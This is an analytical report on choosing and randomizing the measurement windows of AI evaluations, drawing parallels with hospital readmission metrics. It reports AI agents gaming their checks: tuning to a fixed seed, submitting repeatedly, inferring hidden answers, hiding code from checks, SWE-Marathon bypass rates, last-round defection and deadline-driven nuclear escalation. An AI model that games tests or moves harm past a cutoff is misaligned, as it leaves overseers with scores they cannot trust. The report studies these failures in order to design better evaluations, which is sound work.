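| Two-legged walking robot | Fitted the controller to the one random seed in use | 301.5 | About 12 on average over 100 episodes |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Made its results more variable and submitted 311 times | 1,501 at best | 484 on average |
| Predicting fluid flow | Worked out the hidden answers from the reported errors | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best physics model |
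| Autolifter, a coding task | Moved an answer-based program into a folder exempt from checks | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best intended solution |

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance events in a simulation. The walking-robot judge used the same seed for every submission, so the agent could tune a controller to that one run. This is neglect of the unmeasured episodes because the agent did not move failures from the measured seed to the others. With a new seed for each submission, the controller would have averaged about 12.

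In NetHack, the agent removed a fixed seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. New seeds would not have been enough there, because when the judge keeps only the best of many submissions, an agent can raise its score by submitting repeatedly until it gets lucky. Averaging scores over many hidden seeds would fix both tasks.

The Autolifter agent came closer to relabelling, because it put its program where the rules did not apply. The developers revised or dropped the affected tasks. They had sometimes tried to provoke cheating, so their examples show what agents can do but not how often they do it.

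*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often agents try to bypass the checks on their work. The researchers gave agents 20 large software projects, such as building a payments service or rewriting a program in another language. Thirteen combinations of a model and an agent program tried each project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. The researchers then searched the records for bypass attempts with the help of a language model.

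Agents took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the hidden checks or reading a solution file, in 13.8% of runs. The submitted work contained a clear bypass in 10.2% of runs, or 132. About three-quarters of the agents that began an exploit therefore submitted a bypass. None of the bypasses earned any reward.

That perfect record covers only the exploits the researchers found. They could have missed an agent that tuned its program to the tests without leaving a trace, and that agent may have earned a reward too. Desai and colleagues therefore treat 10.2% as a lower bound.

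The rate of clear bypasses varied widely between models. Among those with 200 runs each, it was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The agent program also mattered. In a sample of failed runs, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures with one program and 24% with another.

These agents exploited the content of the checks rather than when the checks ended. The projects had time limits of two to ten hours, but the researchers did not tell the agents the limits, so the results provide little evidence of how an agent behaves near a deadline.

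### Costs that arrive after submission

After a program passes its tests, people still have to read, repair and change it. Suppose an agent copies the same 20 lines into ten files instead of writing one shared function. The tests pass either way, but a programmer who later finds a mistake in those lines has to correct it in ten places. The finished code looks the same whatever the agent's reason for copying. If the agent could easily have written the shared function, the tests have encouraged neglect. If it copied the lines to save effort before the deadline, it has delayed work until a time when nobody is scoring it.

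*SWE-Marathon* has unusually broad tests but does not measure problems that appear after submission. It checks some projects with thousands of hidden tests, comparisons with an existing program, or limits on running time. For some applications, a second agent also clicks through the finished product to see whether it works for a user. The final score is the lower of the two results, so the agent being tested cannot make up for a broken interface with good results on the other tests. Because the evaluation ends at submission, a program that is hard to change can score as well as one that is easy to change.

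Many agents neglected problems even within the window. Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate checking in all but two of the 526 failures they could attribute to the agent. Better testing before submission could plausibly have exposed the defects. An agent that misses faults it will be scored on may well miss faults that appear only months later, but these failures do not show that it shifted harm to a later date.

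*EdgeBench* offers limited evidence on whether agents can build on their own earlier work. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. The continuous runs scored 43.0 on average, against 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. The agent's early work and its memory of what it had tried evidently helped more than they hurt. In a continuous run, an agent may also suffer from its own shortcuts before the scoring ends. But twelve hours of work by one agent is very different from years of changes by many people, and a real project often passes to someone who didn't write any of the code.

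### Games with a known last round

Repeated games come closer to testing time cutoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Defecting always earns more points in a single round, but in a longer game the other player can retaliate. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so a player who wants only points should defect in that round.

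Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play games of this kind. The instructions for the prisoner's dilemma stated that there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, but never in round 10. Its written reasoning also shifted from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

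Other models behaved differently in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

Gemini's sudden change is the kind of jump that researchers looked for in hospitals at day 30 and did not find. The model met all the conditions for exploiting a boundary: it had the date, controlled its own move, and gained by defecting. It harmed the other player when retaliation was no longer possible, but it did not move a bad outcome from one side of the cutoff to the other, so the jump is not displacement. Defecting is also the textbook answer in a game played for points, so the result does not show that the model would treat people this way when the consequences are real.

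Cooperation did not drop this way when the game's length was hidden. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the instructions gave the current round number but not the total, which was always 15, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. The contrast suggests that models need to know when a game will end to act on it, but the two studies differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison.

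Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, instead told models the probability that each round would be the last. Suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. If each round has a probability p of being the last, the game lasts 1/p rounds on average, and the expected totals are:

- Always cooperating earns 3/p.
- Always defecting earns 5 + (1/p − 1), because only the first round pays 5.

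Cooperating earns more whenever p is below one half. The table compares this prediction with the behavior of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which played against each other and against simple programmed strategies.

| Chance that a round is the last | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
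| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

When a short horizon made defection the better choice, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while OpenAI's model cooperated more than before. The researchers ran each tournament only once, and both models are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between the models.

Uncertainty about when a game will end can also affect cooperation, even when the average length is the same. An experiment on people compared games with random endings to games with fixed ones. In games averaging two rounds, people cooperated 27.4% of the time when the ending was random and 10.1% when it was fixed. In games averaging four rounds, the figures were 37.6% and 21.4%. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) adapted this experiment to test six language models. The models also cooperated more when future rounds were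 possible, but they generally adjusted less than people did to changes in the game.

Deadlines appeared to have a large effect in simulated nuclear crises, although the evidence is limited. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival powers. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one. In the games with deadlines, it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid losing when time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. There were only 21 games, and the crises differed between games with and without deadlines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. When the winner is decided at a deadline, players also have good reason to act before it, whatever happens afterward.

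None of these experiments can show what the hospital records showed, because the games stop at the cutoff. Affonso's game ends after round 10, so researchers can't check what happens next, as they could by counting patients who returned on day 31. A closer counterpart would be a 20-round game in which only the first ten rounds count towards a model's score. If the model could also choose when to take an unavoidable loss, researchers could see whether it delayed the loss until round 11, and whether it still did so when the instructions didn't mention the cutoff.

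## How long and how wide should the window of an AI evaluation be?

An AI evaluation should count every serious kind of harm that the system could plausibly cause, and stay open until the slowest of them would normally have appeared. If it stays open longer than that, the results depend more and more on chance and on other people, and evaluators can run fewer tests. If a system can influence how its failures are recorded, counting more kinds of event will usually help more than waiting longer.

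### When a longer window measures the wrong thing

Thirty days is the most common window in research on hospital readmissions, but *Readmission After Geriatric Inpatient Care*, a review of how researchers define readmission, found no study that gave an explicit medical reason for that window.

In 2016 David Chin and colleagues asked how much a patient's return has to do with the hospital, and whether that changes as the days pass. AJMC's *Are 30-Day Hospital Readmissions Really a Good Measure of Quality?* describes their data, which covered older Medicare patients with heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia in Arizona, California, Florida and New York. They used the intraclass correlation:

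ICC = variation between hospitals / (variation between hospitals + variation among patients of the same hospital)

If the ICC is zero, knowing which hospital treated a patient doesn't help predict the patient's risk of returning. The American Hospital Association's *Study* (2016) reported that the differences between hospitals shrank rapidly over the first seven days after discharge. Chin and colleagues inferred that most later returns may depend on patients' homes and communities, and that a window of seven days or less might measure hospital quality more accurately and fairly.

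Another study, of more than 13,000 discharges, supports the same conclusion. Medical Xpress (2015) reports that returns to the hospital in the first week were associated with signs of the acute illness just treated, while returns on days 8–30 depended more on long-term illness.

The extra days can make an evaluation worse, as an invented example shows. Two hospitals each discharge 2,000 patients. In the first week, 8% of patients return to one hospital and 6% to the other, because the second prepares its patients better. Over the next three weeks, another 12% return to each for reasons neither hospital controls.

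| Window | Return rates | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 8% and 6% | 2 points | 0.8 points | 2.5 |
| 30 days | 20% and 18% | 2 points | 1.2 points | 1.6 |

The difference in quality is the same in both rows, but only the 7-day window separates it clearly from chance.

Late returns are also harder to prevent. When Alkayali and colleagues picked out the 5% of patients at highest risk in each period, 58% of those patients returned in the first week, but only 13% in days 22–30. If extra care prevented a fifth of returns, a hospital would have to give it to about 9 of these patients to prevent one return in the first week, and about 39 to prevent one in days 22–30.

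The ICC measures how much hospitals differ, not how much harm they cause. If every hospital in the country sent patients home with the same confusing instructions, the resulting returns would add nothing to the ICC, even though better instructions would prevent them. An interviewee in The Hospitalist's *Do 30-day readmissions mean anything?* therefore goes too far in saying that 97% of the reasons for a return lie outside the hospital. Similarly, a fault that all AI models share will not show up in a ranking of those models, however serious it is.

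Some settings also call for a longer window. *The prevalence and long-term variation of hospital readmission for patients with diabetes* found that most readmitted patients in Tianjin, China, came back 61 to 90 days after their first stay. The 30-day and 60-day rates fell over the years, but the 90-day rate did not, so a 30-day window would have shown an improvement that did not appear at 90 days.

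### Whether early results predict later ones

Evaluators who can't wait for the result they care about often measure something earlier and assume that it predicts that result. For example, the US Department of Labor judged job training agencies by trainees' jobs and pay at the end of the program or 13 weeks later, though the program was supposed to raise people's earnings for much longer.

Heckman and colleagues tested the assumption with a randomized experiment at 16 agencies. Some accepted applicants could enter the program, while others had to stay out for 18 months. Surveys recorded both groups' earnings over 18 months and, for a smaller random sample, over 30 months.

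The official measures recorded how well trainees were doing, while the experiment measured how much the program had helped them. Suppose one trainee earns $300 a week and would have earned $290 without training, and another earns $200 and would have earned $120. The first trainee makes the agency's record look better, but the second gained eight times as much from the training.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without training. Heckman and colleagues therefore began by assuming that training does not change how people rank by earnings, so the median trainee can be compared with the median person in the untrained group. Among women, the lowest fifth earned nothing either way. From there to the 90th percentile, the gain was roughly constant at about $800 over 18 months, and it rose only at the very top. A woman's earnings after training were therefore a poor indicator of how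 much the training had helped her. Among men, the gain was also fairly constant across percentiles.

They then dropped the assumption and compared average gains in groups such as women with little schooling. These are some of the results for women, with standard errors in brackets:

| Group when the experiment began | Gain over 18 months | Gain over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 years of school | $1,029 (643) | −$2,228 (2,577) |
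| Last worked 3–5 months earlier | $171 (954) | −$7,677 (3,485) |
| Receiving welfare payments | $925 (451) | $3,624 (1,631) |
| Not receiving welfare payments | $712 (392) | −$947 (1,462) |

An agency that chose its trainees by the 18-month results might have chosen badly. But the 30-month figures are much less precise, partly because they come from 1,147 women instead of 4,886 and partly because earnings vary more over a longer period. Several of the reversals could be due to chance. Heckman and colleagues conclude that the program's value does not necessarily correlate strongly with short-term measures, which is a weaker claim than saying the correlation is negative.

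Comparing trainees with an untrained group made it possible to measure the gain from training. A survey of trainees alone, even after 30 months, would have credited the training with the success of people who would have prospered anyway. An AI evaluation with a long horizon needs a comparison group for the same reason.

### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Statisticians call an early measurement that predicts a slower outcome a surrogate outcome. In 1989 Ross Prentice set out a strict condition for using one to judge a treatment:

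P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome. The condition requires that once you know S, knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help you predict Y any better. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome must pass through the surrogate, and the surrogate must predict the outcome.

A single measure rarely meets this condition. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a surrogate index. Researchers use older data that include both the early measures and the later outcome to estimate a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. They then apply the formula to the early results of a new experiment and compare the average prediction for the treated and untreated groups. In a job training experiment in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's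 effect on employment over nine years.

The method assumes that the early measures capture the whole effect of the treatment, and that they predict the later outcome as well in the new experiment as in the old data. Rewarding an agent for the early measures can break both assumptions.

Suppose a coding agent writes 100 programs and 50 of them pass a set of tests. Six months later, 90% of the programs that passed are still working well, and 40% of those that failed are working after repairs, for a total of 65. The developer then trains the agent on the tests, and 90 programs pass. If the training made the 40 additional programs as sound as the others that passed, 85 would be working well after six months, as the old formula predicts. If the agent only learned what the tests check, the total is still 65. The share of passing programs that last has dropped from 90% to 68%, and the formula overstates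 the result by 20 programs. (These numbers are invented.)

The shopping chatbot in the previous section, whose training rewarded customers' early ratings, is a real example.

More detailed measurement does not remove this risk. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so developers increasingly score individual steps. The survey warns that the step scores used in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, an agent trained on a mistaken idea of progress would still score well on the test. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some of their early measures out of training.

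### Counting days in hospital instead of readmissions

A designer can also widen the window. Medicare's measure of excess days in acute care adds up the days a patient spends in the emergency department, under observation or back in hospital for an unplanned admission within 30 days of discharge. It then compares the hospital's average with the number expected for its patients:

excess days = actual days per 100 discharges − expected days per 100 discharges

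Suppose one patient returns for five days as an inpatient and another for two days under observation. The HRRP counts one readmission, while the wider measure counts seven days. If the hospital relabels a two-day readmission as observation, the HRRP's count falls by one but the wider measure's count stays the same.

Wadhera and colleagues compared the two measures at 3,173 hospitals, using discharges from July 2014 to June 2019. Physician's Weekly gives these results:

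| Condition | Hospitals whose penalty status would change | Agreement between rankings (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 27.0% | 0.45 |
| Heart attack | 28.3% | 0.37 |
| Pneumonia | 24.9% | 0.50 |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Small and rural hospitals would do better under the wider measure. For heart failure, the share of rural hospitals facing a penalty would fall from 46.9% to 36.8%.

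The new ranking does not show how many hospitals had been relabelling patients, because the measure both adds new categories and counts a ten-day readmission as ten times worse than a one-day readmission. Weighting readmissions by length gives hospitals a reason to shorten them, perhaps by sending patients to a nursing facility, where the days don't count. Saul Weingart of Tufts Medical Center also objected that neither measure adjusts properly for patients' frailty or social circumstances.

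Medicare uses the wider measure in a separate program, where hospitals lose a quarter of their annual payment increase if they fail to report their data, regardless of the results. In its July 2026 rule, CMS added a version for diabetes, starting with fiscal 2029 payments. From fiscal 2028, the versions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia will include Medicare Advantage patients and use two years of data, like the HRRP's own measures.

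Keeping the wider measure out of the penalty leaves relabelling profitable, but it also gives hospitals less reason to manipulate that measure, so CMS can use it to check the one that affects their pay. Hospitals still have some reason to care about the wider measure because its results are public.

### Whether to lengthen the window or widen it

Let F(T) be the share of all harmful events that happen by time T, and let u be the share that falls into categories the measure leaves out. If u is the same at all times, the measure catches (1 − u) × F(T). Extending the horizon from T to T′ adds:

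(1 − u) × [F(T′) − F(T)]

Including the missing categories adds u × F(T). Widening therefore catches more events than lengthening when:

u / (1 − u) > [F(T′) − F(T)] / F(T)

Heart failure patients return about half as often in the second month after discharge as in the first, so doubling the window from one month to two would catch about 50% more returns. In national data for the three original conditions, observation stays and emergency visits made up 36.4% of returns, so widening the window to count them alongside readmissions would catch about 57% more, slightly better than lengthening it. But if emergency visits are too minor to include, widening adds only about 12%, and lengthening catches far more.

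The choice of window depends on which events the agent can move and which it causes, as well as on how many there are. Hospitals barely delayed readmissions, but observation stays accounted for up to about half of the apparent improvement. A second month would also mostly add returns that hospitals can do little about. For readmissions, this favors widening the window to include observation stays rather than lengthening it. Widening would not help with long-term care hospitals, where the problem was the date of discharge.

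The measure misses the share u however large T becomes. AI agents can often choose what they write in a log or where they save a file, so relabelling may be easier for them than for hospitals.

### How AI results change with the horizon

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has language models run a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the company's cash at the end. Advertising and product development cost money immediately, but the revenue arrives weeks later.

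Three of the 16 models finished their best run with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A simple program with fixed rules made $15.8 million. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested made a profit. A 50-day evaluation would not have shown that some models could earn millions.

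The agents knew about the shorter deadline, so the 50-day results can't be treated as the first 50 days of a 500-day run. Chen and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that models are also weak at short-term goals. But 50 days may be too short for investments to pay off, in which case even a good manager would lose money.

The 500-day score is also too narrow because it counts only cash, so a company with no customers could score as well as a healthy one. GPT-5.6 Sol's company had lost all its customers by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's had none left well before the end. Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week, but a forecast it wrote on day 469 had weekly spending on operations falling from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. The cut may have had other reasons, but it suits a score that ignores any customer who leaves after day 500. Adding the value of the remaining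 customers to the score would fix this better than adding another 500 days, which would only move the problem to day 1,000.

Long runs are also noisy and expensive. Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its average final balance was about $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in model fees.

The horizon can even decide which of two methods looks better. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. In Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, agents spent 12 hours writing programs to play five computer games. Some agents kept the same harness throughout, while others paused regularly so that a second agent could revise it. These are the average scores across the five games:

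| Time | GPT-5.4, fixed | GPT-5.4, revised | Claude Opus 4.8, fixed | Claude Opus 4.8, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 41.0 | 32.8 | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| 4 hours | 42.0 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 48.8 |
| 12 hours | 45.9 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 54.7 |

With GPT-5.4, an evaluator would have chosen the fixed harness after two hours but the revised one after 12. The evidence for this reversal is weak, since each score averages two runs and one game about running a transport company accounts for most of the early gap. With Claude Opus 4.8, the revised harness led from the start, and its lead grew from about one point to six.

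These scores record the best result so far, so they can never fall. Scoring this way makes sense if a user can keep the best program and discard the rest, but it would hide late damage. In *CEO-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point and finished its best run with $33,000. Its best-so-far score would have been $6.58 million.

Short tests can also miss a sudden collapse. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, asked agents to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to reveal each one. The table shows how often three of the nine models reached the end:

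| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

All three models date from 2024, and current ones can complete far longer tasks, so the step counts are out of date. The shape of the decline is more useful. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, it should complete H steps with probability r^H. Qwen's 87% over eight steps implies an r of about 0.983, which predicts 76% over 16 steps, but the actual figure was 13%. The formula fails here because it assumes agents are equally reliable at every step. In Mittal's longer runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

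These late failures differ from late readmissions because nobody else was acting in the simulated task, so an error at step 16 came from the agent and its earlier steps. A longer window can therefore remain a fair test in a closed simulation, but in real use other people and events affect the outcome more as time passes.

### A procedure for choosing the horizon

Evaluators can start by listing the harms a system might cause, how long each usually takes to appear and where someone would notice it. This invented list is for an agent that maintains a company's billing software:

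| Possible harm | Average delay | Where it would show | Serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button stops working | 1 hour | Automated tests | No |
| Private data ends up in a log file | 3 days | Security review | Yes |
| Customers are charged the wrong amount | 20 days | Complaints and accounts | Yes |
| The code becomes slow to change | 120 days | Hours spent on later repairs | Moderately |

The third column determines how wide the window should be. Evaluators who read only the test results will miss three of the four harms, however long the window is. Some harms depend on how often people use the software or how many steps the agent takes, so evaluators should measure the delay before these harms appear in uses or steps instead of days.

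The slowest serious harm sets the length. If it is equally likely to surface on any day until it does, the share that has appeared by time T is:

share = 1 − e^(−T/m)

If the average delay m is 20 days, a 30-day window would catch 78% of the wrong charges and a 46-day window would catch 90%. The evaluators might choose 46 days. Over that period they should also follow similar software that people or an older agent maintain, because customers complain about bills for many reasons unrelated to the new agent.

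Evaluators should report results as a curve, for example after 1, 7, 21 and 46 days, rather than only at the end. A curve shows whether harm is still accumulating when the window closes and whether the ranking of two systems depends on the measurement date. It should show the state of the software on each day rather than its best state so far. Evaluators should also report what the agent knew about how long the evaluation would last.

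By day 46, evaluators would have found only about a third of the slow-to-change code. To find the rest, they can follow a small random sample of projects for a year or more. The rarer the harm they want to detect, the larger the sample must be. If late harm affects 5% of projects, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 39%, and evaluators would need about 300 projects to raise it to 95%.

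The long sample also lets evaluators check whether their early measures still predict later results. If later failures become more common among projects that looked good on day 46, the evaluators need to replace those measures or wait longer.

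## How should measurement horizons be randomized?

Evaluators should draw the last day of scoring at random from a wide range, keep the draw secret, and give extra weight to late harms, because scoring in many runs will end before those harms occur. A random end date removes most of the gain from delaying harm briefly, but not from delaying it for a long time or from relabelling. Several research teams have put AI agents in games with random endings, but nobody seems to have tested whether randomizing stops agents from moving harm past a cutoff.

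### What a day's delay saves

Let T be the last day that counts, and let S(t) be the chance that T is at least t. Suppose a harm costs the agent h if it counts. If it happens on day t, its average cost is:

expected charge = h × S(t)

Delaying the harm by one day therefore saves:

h × [S(t) − S(t + 1)]

The part in brackets is the chance that scoring ends on exactly day t. A fixed window puts all of that chance on one day, and a random horizon spreads it out. For a harm due on day 30, three schedules compare as follows:

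| Horizon | Chance that the harm counts | Saved by waiting one day | Saved by waiting until day 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 days | 100% | h | h |
| Any length from 21 to 40 days, equally likely | 55% | 0.05h | 0.55h |
| 97% chance of continuing each day | 40.1% | 0.012h | 0.11h |

In the earlier invented example, each counted event cost the agent $1,100 and each day of delay cost $200, so under a fixed 30-day window the agent delayed the events of the last five days. If T is equally likely to fall on any day from 21 to 40, a day's delay saves at most $55 on average, and the agent delays nothing. Even a six-day range would be enough, since $1,100 ÷ 6 is about $183, which is less than $200. In general, the number of days in the range has to be greater than the cost of an event divided by the daily cost of delay.

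If the agent loses nothing by waiting, no range of horizons is long enough to prevent delay. The agent waits until day 41, much as long-term care hospitals held patients until the payment threshold. Randomization doesn't stop relabelling either, because at $500 an event it is still cheaper than the expected charge for any event due through day 31.

### When the agent can tell that scoring continues

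These savings assume that the agent cannot tell whether scoring has ended. If the run stops when scoring stops, an agent still running on day t can infer that T has not passed. It should then weight a later day τ by S(τ)/S(t), the adjustment given in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022).

With a range of 21 to 40 days, an agent still running on day 40 can be certain that it is the last day, so delaying an event by one day again saves the full h. In the example, the agent would delay the events of days 36 to 40, as many as under the fixed window, although only a quarter of runs last until day 36.

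A constant chance of continuing avoids the problem. If a run has a 97% chance of continuing each day, there is always a 3% chance that today is the last day, however long the run has lasted. No other kind of schedule has this property.

### Late harm still costs too little

Over a whole run, the average charge is the sum of each day's harm multiplied by S(t). Reinforcement learning uses the same sum to discount later rewards. If the evaluation has a 97% chance of continuing each day, an agent should act as if the evaluation lasted forever but harm mattered 3% less with each successive day. Harm on day 30 has 40% of its full weight, and harm on day 90 has 6%.

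Discounting can cause more harm than the fixed window did. Suppose again that the agent can prevent an event for $700 and cannot relabel. Under the fixed window, it prevented the events of days 1 to 27 and delayed the last three. With a 97% chance of continuing, the expected charge drops below $700 after day 14, so the agent no longer delays any events but prevents only 14 of the 30.

Hiding the daily chance of ending changes the weights again, because an agent that is unsure of the chance should take a long run as a sign that endings are rare. Under a common form of this uncertainty, described in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), the weight on later days falls much more slowly. If the agent's average guess is a 3% chance each day, harm on day 90 carries about 27% of its full weight, compared with 6% if the agent knew the chance was 3%. Evaluators who hide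 the chance therefore cannot be sure what incentive they have created.

### Giving late harm its full weight

To correct the undercharging, evaluators can divide each harm they observe by the chance that they would have observed it. A harm on day t then costs h/S(t) if it counts, and its expected charge is the same on every date:

S(t) × h/S(t) = h

In the example, the agent now expects to pay $1,100 for an event on any day, so preventing it for $700 is always worthwhile.

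The method dates back at least to the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who called it Russian roulette, according to *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums* (2019). *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (2021) proves that its estimate of a series' sum is correct on average, including when the series is finite.

The price is noise. The charge for a single harm has a variance of h² × (1/S(t) − 1). With a 97% chance of continuing:

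| Harm on day | Chance that it counts | Weight if it counts | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40.1% | 2.5 | 1.5h² |
| 90 | 6.4% | 15.5 | 14.5h² |

*On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) warns that stopping too early can make the variance infinite. That would happen here if harms kept arriving at a steady rate and the horizon had no maximum.

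Suppose the evaluators set a maximum of 90 days. The average run is then scored for about 30 days, but the weights make the agent's expected charges the same as under a fixed 90-day window. This triples the effective horizon at roughly the same running cost. However, the jump in expected charge returns, because a harm on day 90 has an expected charge of h and a harm on day 91 has none. The agent in the example would delay the events of days 86 to 90 until after day 90.

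The jump is much larger for an agent that can tell it is still being scored. By day 90, which about one run in six reaches, a single event would cost the agent about $17,000, and it would gain by delaying everything due from day 59 onward. Weighting therefore makes it more important to hide from the agent whether scoring has ended.

Evaluators can soften the jump by letting the expected charge fall evenly from h on day 60 to zero on day 90. An agent that can't tell whether scoring continues then saves less than $40 by delaying a day, but harms in the last month count for less. The charge has to fall to zero at some point in any evaluation with a maximum length, so the designer can choose only how steeply it falls.

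A simpler design uses two window lengths. In the earlier billing-software example, evaluators followed every project for 46 days and a small random sample for a year. If the sample is one project in ten, they can count each harm found after day 46 ten times. The average project then needs 78 days of observation instead of 365. Sampling adds no noise to the estimate of early harms, but it adds a variance of 9h² for each late harm of size h.

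Weights work only if the final result is a sum. If a company will cancel a release after a single serious harm, the chance that a harm at time t stops the release is S(t), however much weight the evaluators give late harms.

Experience in training neural networks also gives reason for modest expectations. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) used random cutoffs and compensating weights to train a network that predicts text, and the error fell from 1.43 to 1.40 bits per character. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that random cutoffs work little better than regular ones in practice, most likely in part because a fairly short stretch of the past captures most of what matters. Those networks could not benefit from exploiting a cutoff, so the results aren't evidence about deterrence. But they suggest that when late effects are small, correcting for them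 may not be worth the noise it adds.

### What agents learn from a time limit

Reinforcement-learning researchers have seen software exploit a known time limit in simple tasks. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as it could in 300 time steps. When its input included the time remaining, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which the researchers called a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but scoring had already ended. A robot trained without that input did not learn the leap.

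Pardo and colleagues also describe a task that isolates the problem. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, where it earns 1 point immediately and loses 1 point on every later step. If the episode has a known length, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. If the episode instead has a 97% chance of continuing after each step, a jump earns 1 point and loses about 32 on average, so the agent should never jump.

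Their own remedy was not a random end. When the time limit cut off an episode, they added the training program's estimate of the reward still to come:

training target = r + γ × v(s′)

Here r is the last reward, γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the estimated value of the situation the agent has reached. A robot about to fall has a low estimated value, so leaping at the last second no longer improves its score. With this change, a robot trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. The method needs a reliable estimate of what comes next, which evaluators may have for a hopping robot but probably not for code that people will maintain for years.

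Language models respond to endings less consistently. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in a stated last round looks like the robot's leap. But in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found no last-round defection when models from the older, open Qwen 2.5 family played a game about contributing to a shared pot. These models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but which round they were in did not affect their contributions.

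The wording of the instructions may matter more than the actual chance of another round. In one comparison, Zheng and colleagues had models play two versions of a game that lasted exactly one round. The instructions stated a fixed length in one version and a zero probability of continuing in the other. Models cooperated 33% of the time with the probability wording and 16% with the fixed wording.

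Most of that gap came from Claude 3.5, which went from 37.5% to 100%, and Claude 3.7, which went from 25% to 62.5%. In games averaging four rounds, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less when the ending was random. An evaluation that compares random with fixed endings should therefore keep the wording as similar as possible, or it may measure the effect of the wording.

### Evaluations that already use random endings

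Most long business simulations still end at a fixed time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for one simulated year and is scored on the money it has left at the end. The startup simulation by Chen and colleagues also has a fixed end. Random endings are more common in research on repeated games, where they imitate a relationship with no known end.

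How much protection random horizons would give against delayed harms depends on how they are randomized. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), each game has a 0.99 probability of continuing after every round, up to a maximum of 500 rounds. Fewer than 1% of games should reach the maximum. Delaying a harm by ten rounds would lower its chance of being counted by about 10%.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) guarantees 200 rounds and then continues after each one with probability 0.75, which adds three rounds on average. An agent that could delay a harm from round 200 to round 210 would avoid 94% of the expected charge. The design suits a study of cooperation, but it would give little protection against an agent that can wait ten rounds.

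Other studies hide the end without randomizing it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) told agents that the number of periods was unknown, but the program always stopped by period 10. This may be enough for a single test, but an agent that trains on many such games can learn the limit.

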